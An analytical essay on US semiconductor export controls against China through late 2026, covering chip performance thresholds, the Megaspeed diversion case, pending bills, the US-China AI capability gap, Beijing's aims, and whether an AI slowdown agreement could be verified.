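The Commerce Department's licence rule bases its definition of an "advanced" chip on arithmetic speed, measured as total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Chips usually do half as many operations per second when the numbers are twice as long, so TPP is about the same at either length.

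Nvidia's specifications for the H100, its leading chip of 2022, list 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second. That figure assumes a shortcut that skips zeros, and the rule doesn't count the extra speed this provides. Without the shortcut, the H100 performs 989.5 trillion operations a second, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832.

| Chip | Trillions of 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Links to other chips (gigabytes per second) | Above the 2022 limits? | Above the main 2023 limit? |
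|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for China only if it scored at least 4,800 on this measure and its links to other chips carried at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia kept the H100's arithmetic speed, cut the speed of its links to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the result to China as the H800. Slower links matter when thousands of chips train one model together, because the chips have to keep exchanging results, but good engineers can work around much of the problem in software.

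In October 2023 the Commerce Department stopped considering how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. A total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 was now enough by itself to restrict a chip, which stopped sales of Nvidia's H800 to China. The department also added a test of performance per square millimetre, to prevent buyers from assembling a forbidden amount of compute from small, dense chips, and extended the restrictions to the foreign branches of Chinese companies.

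Nvidia responded with the H20. Its TPP is less than half the main limit and just under 2,400, the level at which a lower tier of controls began for most designs. But Nvidia gave it faster memory than the H100 has. Running a finished model often depends more on memory than on arithmetic, so the H20 is considerably better at running models than one would expect from its TPP. Any fixed threshold gives chipmakers a reason to design around it in this way, and regulators who measure the wrong thing may not find out until the chips have shipped.

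### From the Diffusion Rule to the H200

The Biden administration's last major measure, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have extended chip export licensing worldwide. Eighteen close allies would have been able to buy chips almost without limit, most other countries would have faced quotas, and China and other countries under American arms embargoes would have remained barred. Officials wanted to keep the largest data centres in friendly countries and to stop Chinese companies from buying chips through other countries. Nvidia and several governments objected that customers with quotas would turn to Chinese suppliers. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It promised a replacement, which took eighteen months to arrive.

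That same month Trump toured the Gulf and agreed to large chip deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, including a planned five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Some hawks feared that the chips would end up in China or be used by Chinese customers, citing past ties between the Emirati company G42 and Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips. David Sacks replied that the server racks stand eight feet tall and weigh two tons, so inspectors could easily check that they were still there. He also argued that if America refused to sell to Gulf states, they would build their data centres with Huawei. In November 2025 Commerce approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's top chips, or their equivalent, to each country's main AI company.

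The Trump administration reversed its policy on Nvidia's H20 chip within three months. In April 2025 it required a licence to export the chip to China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge. In July, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump, the administration promised to grant the licences, and in August it asked for 15 per cent of the revenue from the sales. Sacks wanted Nvidia to compete for the Chinese market with an older chip rather than leave the whole market to Huawei. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick hoped that Chinese developers would become "addicted" to American technology. Chinese regulators soon discouraged companies from buying the H20.

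In December 2025 Trump went further and agreed to license sales of the H200 to China. The chip has the H100's arithmetic speed and more memory, and its TPP is more than three times the 2023 limit and nearly seven times the H20's. According to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026), the government would take 25 per cent of the price, limit sales to half the volume sold to American customers, and make sellers check that the buyer wasn't the Chinese military. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said "this decision is nuts". Within days Sacks himself acknowledged that China was turning the chips down because it wanted semiconductor independence.

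The administration granted licences in May 2026, but H200 sales in China made up less than one per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the second quarter, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Shipments had stopped by the end of November, and an analyst quoted in Tao's *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026), a report for China's state-run *Global Times*, expected a long halt to speed up the move to domestic chips. The sales therefore gave China much less compute than Sullivan feared and created little of the dependence Lutnick hoped for.

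### The November 2026 rule

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department filed the most important controls of Trump's second term, which took effect three days later. Commerce's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. "Super intelligence" in the title means ordinary AI, because Trump had ordered agencies to use the new term.

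The full text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), makes three main changes:

- Sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that they know will provide Chinese companies with a significant amount of compute. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt.
- Sales to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil need a licence unless the buyer is American.
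- Chinese chip designers have fewer ways to get advanced chips made in foreign factories.

The interim final rule also formally repeals the Diffusion Rule. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" compute at a combined TPP of 12 million, in one data centre or several working as one. That is about 760 H100s, while the largest American companies use hundreds of thousands of chips. A Chinese company could still rent enough compute for modest research, but far too little to train a leading model.

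Officials will judge licence applications case by case, so the new requirement falls short of a ban. A later administration, or the same one after a trade deal with Beijing, could approve many of them. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days to obtain a licence. The day after the filing, China's Commerce Ministry said the rule interfered with normal trade between Chinese companies and other countries.

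### Megaspeed

Before November, a Chinese company could get forbidden chips by setting up a firm abroad and disguising its ownership, or by buying from smugglers. It could also rent compute in a foreign data centre, which the rules largely allowed. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, has faced accusations involving all three.

Chris McGuire's *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, draws on *New York Times* reporting for the history of the company Megaspeed. In November 2023, three weeks after the Commerce Department barred sales to Chinese companies' foreign branches, a newly registered Singaporean company took ownership of Megaspeed. Four days later Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider. Megaspeed had no customers and no experience of running data centres, and it ended the year with $5.7 million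 in cash. Yet the Chinese technology company Alibaba agreed to become its main customer, lenders provided billions of dollars, and Megaspeed spent billions on AI chips. Its suppliers needed no licence because Megaspeed was, on paper, Singaporean.

American investigators began looking into Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for its sales records, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no-sell" list while American and Singaporean officials inspected a site. But McGuire reports that Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. One possible source is Aivres, the American affiliate of a Chinese server maker that the United States has blacklisted. The rules allow anyone to sell AI chips to a Chinese company inside the United States, so Aivres could buy them without a licence.

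Commerce did not blacklist Megaspeed and six other companies until 23 November 2026. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a study by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy, cites press reports that Commerce paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the export bureau, then delayed the blacklisting for months. Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, reports that a Republican senator has demanded Commerce's letters to Nvidia, which would help establish what the company knew.

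Nobody has yet proved that Megaspeed sent chips to China. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that Commerce cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not find that any had happened. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. If Alibaba only used the chips over the internet, it may not have broken any rule in force at the time. Morrison Foerster calls the government's claims about the legality of such earlier arrangements "contestable".

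Huang had insisted for years that nobody was diverting Nvidia's chips to China (CBS News, *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips*). On 3 December he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). In his prepared testimony, he said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that Nvidia had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer that would divert them (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). He added that Nvidia had developed software to detect smuggling, but that no company could stop it alone.

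McGuire is harsher. He calls the case at least a massive compliance failure and thinks it shows the danger of leaving enforcement to companies that profit from the sales. He wants investigators to find out how many chips went to which data centres, a number that senators repeatedly asked Huang for and did not get. The case also weakens Sacks's argument about the Gulf, because an inspector can count every rack in a building and still not know who is using the equipment from abroad.

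### Bills before Congress

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party had been asking about these routes well before the Megaspeed scandal. In an April 2025 report on DeepSeek, it concluded that the company relied on tens of thousands of restricted Nvidia chips, and it asked Nvidia about its customers in Southeast Asia. In its October 2025 report, *Selling the Forges of the Future*, the committee found that Chinese chipmakers had bought $38 billion of chipmaking equipment from the five leading toolmakers in 2024, 66 per cent more than in 2022, partly because American, Dutch and Japanese rules did not match. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, welcomed the November 2026 rule as closing loopholes that China had exploited "for years" (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)).

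On 5 December 2026 the three main bills had support in both parties, but none was yet law:

| Bill | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Put the ban on selling China Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips into law for at least 18 months | Approved by the House Foreign Affairs Committee in January 2026; McGuire expects it to pass by the end of the year |
| MATCH Act | Press allies to match American controls on chipmaking machines, and impose American controls on their companies if they refuse | In a package of amendments to the annual defence bill; McGuire expects it to pass by the end of the year |
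| Chip Security Act | Require advanced chips to have a way to confirm their location, and exporters to report diversion | Approved 42–0 by the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March 2026; the Senate version is in the same package |

The MATCH Act may matter most in the long run. It would stop ASML from selling China its deep ultraviolet immersion machines, which are older than its extreme ultraviolet machines but can still make fairly advanced chips. The Dutch government objects. American companies object too, and the trade association that represents Nvidia, OpenAI and Google wrote to Congress that location tracking would reinforce "the perception that U.S. products and services cannot be trusted". That worry is reasonable for a company that wants foreign governments to build on its chips, but the alternative to tracking may be licence requirements for whole countries, which five countries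 already face.

Republicans and Democrats sounded much alike at the December hearing. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, wanted the door to China "slammed shut", while Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, asked why the government had let Nvidia put national security at risk (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* suggests that a bill could win enough votes to override a veto.

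### Containment or market share

Sacks favours a rival to containment, a market-share strategy in which America wins by making other countries depend on its chips and software. Huang also says America must win, and that it should always get the best chips first and in the largest numbers. But he thinks America is safest when the rest of the world, including China, builds on its technology. China is the world's largest semiconductor market, and he argues that a ban surrenders it to Chinese rivals whose products can already do much of what Nvidia's do. Those rivals would then have the income and users to improve their chips and compete abroad. Sacks makes the same argument about Huawei, and adds that Washington gains some leverage over a country that depends on American suppliers. Huang considers fears about Chinese military use of the chips overblown.

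McGuire and Amodei argue for the controls on the grounds that compute is scarce and China can't yet make enough advanced chips of its own. Amodei also sees the controls as protecting the lead that his pacing plan would use for safety. Chhabra entirely rejects the hope that sales will keep China dependent on American chips. He argues that Beijing will buy them only until it can replace them, and that sales until then will make up China's shortfall while its manufacturers catch up.

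Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds of Rhodium estimated how each approach would change the compute gap. In their transactional scenario, Trump lets Chinese companies rent American compute through large American cloud providers. In the strict scenario, the government cancels the H200 licences and enforces the rules on smuggling and remote access. Each figure is the projected ratio of US compute to the combined compute of all Chinese companies.

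| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if China's chip output grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict | 12 | 17 | 5 |

By 2030, China's compute depends about as much on its own chip factories as on American policy. Strict controls reduce it from a fifth of America's to about a seventeenth if those factories do badly, but only from a third to a fifth if they do well.

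Huang's main objection is that controls cause Chinese output to grow. Suppose he is entirely right, so that Chinese manufacturing succeeds under strict controls and stays weak under open sales. On Rhodium's numbers, the American advantage in 2030 is then five to one under either policy, and in 2027 it is still much larger under strict controls than under open sales. Growth in Chinese output can therefore cancel the benefit of strict controls by 2030, but it can't make them the worse policy for compute. Huang has to base his case on other considerations, such as Nvidia's income, the risk of Chinese retaliation and what happens after 2030, when a China with its own chip industry would no longer need American suppliers.

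Renting compute to Chinese companies also has an advantage over selling them chips, because America can switch off compute in an American company's data centre but can't recall an H200 from Shenzhen. The transactional scenario is therefore less dangerous than its ratios suggest, as long as Washington is willing to cut off access. Chinese companies would still keep any models they had already trained on rented chips.

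How much the years before 2030 matter depends on how fast AI is improving. Brookings argued in February 2026 that if superintelligence is close and needs the best chips, delaying China by a few years could be decisive and justify the strictest controls. It added that if progress has levelled off, controls mainly shut American companies out of their largest foreign market and help their Chinese competitors. Sullivan and his co-author Tal Feldman had framed the choice similarly a month earlier, although they favoured tight controls.

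Brookings concluded that progress had levelled off and that controls should therefore be looser. Events since then have contradicted that premise. AI now does a growing share of the work of building its successors, and the day before Huang's Senate hearing, the National Security Agency and several large technology companies urged organisations to upgrade their encryption because of advances in AI. By Brookings' own logic, this is a reason to keep the controls tight, at least for the next few years. It doesn't show how to enforce them, though, and Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle between its two scenarios, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and the White House keeps changing whose advice it takes.

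## Whether China is racing, and what the two governments could agree

The case for keeping chips from China assumes that Chinese AI is close behind American AI, that Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, and that the Chinese state is too. One of these claims can be true while another is false. A country could have excellent models and a government that mostly wants to use them in factories, or a government determined to build superintelligence but too few chips to do it. People in Washington often take evidence for one claim as proof of another, as many did in January 2025.

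### What DeepSeek R1 showed

In December 2024 DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released V3, a general language model that it said had cost about $6 million to train. A month later it released R1, which it made by training V3 further, rewarding it for reasoning its way to correct answers. OpenAI had introduced the same kind of model in September 2024. DeepSeek published R1's weights. Its app rose to the top of Apple's App Store, NBC DFW reported, and Nvidia's share price fell by about 17 per cent as investors worried that cheap training would reduce demand for chips.

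Critics of export controls took R1 as proof that the controls had failed or backfired. Graylin counts DeepSeek's efficiency among the "innovations born of constraint". Hawks concluded that China was a serious competitor and that the controls should be tighter.

Amodei argued that R1 was less surprising than it looked. He estimated that the cost of training a model to a given standard was already falling about fourfold a year. He also judged V3 to be worse than the best American models by an amount worth another factor of two in cost, so one would expect it to cost about an eighth as much as an American model from a year before. Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions of dollars on a model that was still better at many tasks. The $6 million paid for one training run, while DeepSeek reportedly owned 50,000 Nvidia chips worth about $1 billion. Amodei argued that the controls could not have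 stopped a purchase of that size and that their purpose was to keep China from getting millions of chips.

His figures weaken both readings. If DeepSeek wasn't much shorter of chips than its American competitors, scarcity can't explain its efficiency, and the controls hadn't yet slowed it much. R1 proved that a good Chinese team could reproduce an American advance within about four months, but not that Beijing had planned it. According to Graylin, neither government knew much about what DeepSeek was doing before R1 made it famous.

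### How large the gap is

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the clearest recent estimate of the lag. It counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached a given score to when a developer published the weights of a model that matched it. Moonshot, a Beijing company, published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. By 3 December no open model had scored higher than Kimi, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

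Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) also compares open models with closed ones, using an index from the research group Epoch AI and data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI can complete. Bloomberg Intelligence compares scores rather than dates, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives a later figure of the same kind. A 2026 CNAS report gave a range, and reached Chinese readers through Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) expects the gap to widen.

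| Date | Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Amodei | DeepSeek-V3 and American models | 7 to 10 months |
| Spring 2026 | Graylin | Best Chinese and American models | 2 to 3 months |
| June 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence, in ChinaTechNews | Performance scores | 6% |
| 2026 | CNAS, in Huxiu | Chinese and American capabilities | 3 to 12 months |
| September 2026 | Mozilla | Open and closed models | About 4 months |
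| October 2026 | China Daily | Performance | About 3% |
| November 2026 | Ahmed | Forecast for Chinese models | Up to 9 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Best open model and closed models | 93 days |

Kimi scores 337 on Artificial Analysis's index and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 368, a gap that can be described as 8 per cent or as three months. The percentage gap shrinks when a test becomes too easy, because every good model then scores near the top. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against judging all models by one set of benchmarks, since each benchmark reflects the period when it was written.

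A gap measured in months depends heavily on when one measures it, because it grows by a day every day and then shrinks sharply when the trailing side releases a new model. The same lag also means a larger difference in capability when progress is faster. On Mozilla's figures, open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months, and the length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so closed models can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.7, times as long. If the doubling time fell to two months, the same lag would mean tasks more than four times as long.

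Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, makes the gap harder to interpret. *How the US uses chip curbs, investment screening, entity listings* (Hu and Liu, 2026), in the *Global Times*, reports that three American security agencies accused Chinese companies in September 2026 of distillation on an industrial scale. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, told the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party that the practice was serious but could improve a model only so far. His testimony, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), also credits Chinese laboratories with real innovations that American researchers recognise. To the extent that Chinese models depend on distillation, the gap shows how fast a copy can follow an original, and it would widen if American companies blocked the copying.

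It would also widen if they stopped releasing their best models. Raschka notes that laboratories' private models may have reached the scores he compares before their public ones did. Hawks who worry about AGI care most about those private models, because a company can use them to build its next models without selling them. Raschka's comparison also leaves out closed Chinese models, such as ByteDance's Doubao. The public lead is probably three or four months, and the private one could be much longer.

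Under Amodei's pacing plan, democracies may slow down only by the length of their lead. The public lead of four months is far short of the "extra year or two" he wants for alignment research. Either the private lead is much longer, or the plan requires China's cooperation sooner than he would like.

### Models that anyone can download

Most leading Chinese developers publish their weights, which makes it hard for them to keep a lead. Graylin reports that an advanced model the coding company Cursor announced as its own was a modified version of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and Chan says that Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Graylin thinks this could turn Chinese laboratories into development arms for American companies. That Chinese developers publish their best work suggests they don't believe they are about to win permanent dominance. But they could stop publishing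 at any time, and Alibaba is already debating whether it gives up too much revenue by doing so.

China's open-weight models are a bigger problem for those who define the race as one for market share. Developers have downloaded Qwen models more than 700 million times and built over 180,000 other models from them. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), David Edelman, a former White House official, says American companies privately tell him that they are uneasy about Chinese models but use them anyway, because they cost about 5 per cent as much as American ones. European governments fear that Washington could cut off their access to a closed American model, but it can't cut off a model whose weights are already on a European server.

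Washington also cannot impose safeguards on Chinese open-weight models. The CNAS report makes this point about cyberattacks and biology. It notes that DeepSeek's R1 scored 38.6 per cent on a virology test on which people averaged 22.6. CNAS wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of any major Chinese release. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered its agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems. According to Mozilla, Washington also considered banning open weights but decided against it. Graylin says that no ministry designed the open-weight strategy. Alibaba wanted cloud customers, and DeepSeek wanted to attract researchers.

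### What Beijing is trying to do

Chan told the committee that Chinese policymakers want AI to make the rest of the economy more productive and are not aiming for AGI. On the Brookings podcast he described the Chinese as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". The State Council's AI+ Initiative of August 2025 aims for 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Chan reports that the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030) gives priority to "embodied AI", meaning robots and other machines that act in the physical world, and calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American controls on chips.

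Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies Chinese AI policy, also emphasises Beijing's interest in practical applications. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh goes furthest, arguing in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there is little evidence that the Chinese state is racing to superintelligence, and that acting as though it were is itself dangerous.

Spending fits this reading. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent some $80 billion in 2025. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned $650 billion for 2026. But Chan himself attributes China's priorities partly to shortages of chips and capital, so Chinese companies might spend less even if China wanted to race.

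Beijing's treatment of Nvidia's chips is better evidence. Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20 and required approval for the H200. A government that expected AGI within two or three years, and thought the first country to build it would dominate the world, would hardly turn away foreign chips while its laboratories were short of compute. Chan does see a "Manhattan Project-like program" in China, but its goal is a self-sufficient semiconductor industry.

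Some company heads are far more ambitious. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has called AGI his company's goal, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as a stage on the way to superintelligence. So some Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, even if their government isn't. Hawks point out that the Communist Party can direct these companies whenever it likes, and Graylin accepts this. Amodei wrote that DeepSeek's researchers seemed curious and likeable but were "beholden to an authoritarian government".

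Hawks reply more broadly that a government can change its mind in a week, while its rivals need years to build chip factories and data centres in response. China could also expand its electricity supply quickly, as it added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025. Amodei adds that Beijing doesn't have to win a race to AGI to become dangerous, because at equal levels of AI it could put more of its talent and industry to military use. These are good reasons for the United States to keep an advantage in chips, which take longest to replace, but weaker reasons for it to sprint to superintelligence, because a Chinese crash programme would need enormous data centres that would probably be visible to American satellites.

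Edelman agrees with Chan that "race" is too simple, but he thinks the idea is more deeply built into Chinese policy than into American policy. In the United States, he sees it largely as a justification for things the government already wanted to do.

American talk of a race could also help to create one. Something similar has already happened in semiconductors, where Chan says two rounds of American controls sent "shockwaves" through the Chinese system and made self-sufficiency a priority. Nvidia had at least 90 per cent of China's AI chip market before 2023, and by 2025 Chinese chips had nearly 41 per cent. Nobody has shown a similar change in Beijing's attitude to AGI. But Chinese leaders read American policy documents, and the promises of "global dominance in AI" in them give those leaders a reason to reconsider that attitude.

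### How China answers

Amodei's September essay asked Washington to keep chips from China and, eventually, to seek an agreement with it. China's commerce ministry treated the chief executive's essay as if it were US government policy, taking it as more evidence that Washington wants "technological hegemony" (Stan 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

Three Chinese researchers made more specific objections in the *Global Times*. Xiang Ligang, who comments on telecoms policy, said that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University observed that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-weight models. Liu Shaoshan of the Shenzhen Institute argued that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". The newspaper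 is state-owned and chose these commentators to suit its case, but the tension Xiang identified is real. As in the racing model, added enmity can cancel the safety gained from a longer lead.

In July 2025, the same month as Trump's plan, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai, and his government published a Global AI Governance Action Plan. China presents these proposals as a way to help poorer countries share in AI. They also serve its own interests, because it is behind in chips and ahead in cheap models, but they may still be sincere.

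### What the governments have agreed

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, rather than AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Schmidt's commission had asked for this promise three years earlier. Chinese and Western researchers, including the Turing Award winners Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, have met since 2023 in the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In Beijing in March 2024 they went further than the two presidents later did, proposing that no AI should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Their statements are not binding, but diplomats could use the wording, which experts from both countries have already accepted.

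Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. At their May summit in Beijing, officials agreed on shared guardrails for advanced models, according to *US, China agree on AI safeguards for advanced models* (2026), from the trade publication MLex. Yet, as CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* points out, neither government's official summary explicitly mentioned technology competition, so the guardrails can't have been very firm.

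The Washington summit in September produced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts valued the new working groups. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but China's statement uses "AI" throughout. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements.

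Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. But in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he refers first to "any military decisions" and then to "major" operations. A promise limited to major operations would leave room for many autonomous weapons. Washington had tightened its chip controls three days before the meeting, but the talks went ahead, which suggests that the two governments can discuss AI incidents while fighting over chips.

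### Whether anyone could verify a slowdown

None of these agreements requires inspections, and it would be hard to verify that a chain of command includes a human. A slowdown would require them, because each side would be giving up something valuable and would want to know that the other had done the same. Inspectors would have to establish how many advanced chips each country has, where they are, and whether anyone is using them to train a model beyond the agreed limit.

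*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), by Yonadav Shavit, describes one way to verify an agreement on AI training. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. The developer would give a record of the training to inspectors, who would rerun short stretches of it to check that it produced the snapshots. Inspectors would also track chips from the factory so that nobody could stockpile them in secret.

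Hawks doubt that this would work in China. NIPP expects the Communist Party to cheat as earlier treaty partners did, and the Megaspeed affair shows how hard it is to trace chips even in Singapore. Containment makes the problem worse by pushing China toward Huawei's chips, because Washington has much better records of Nvidia's. Computers that serve customers may also look much like computers running thousands of AI researchers, the use that Amodei most wants to slow.

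Falling costs would also make any limit harder to enforce. Amodei thought smugglers could hide $1 billion of activity but would struggle to hide $10 billion. If the cost of reaching a given level of AI keeps falling fourfold a year, as he estimated in 2025, a project that costs $10 billion today will cost $2.5 billion next year and about $600 million the year after. A ban on passing today's level would become easy to evade in about two years. But slower research would probably slow the fall in costs, and two years is about as much time as Amodei hoped to gain for alignment. So verification might work for a temporary pause even if it could not support a permanent ban.

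Smaller agreements need much less trust. Chan suggests common safety protocols and a way to share information about suspicious use, since criminals can split a dangerous task between American and Chinese models so that neither company sees the whole task. Both governments would benefit from catching these criminals, even if they distrust each other.

A verified slowdown also lacks American backing. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI. Xi may have been offering something he would never let inspectors check. Washington could find out by proposing inspections, but it would have to open American data centres to them as well.
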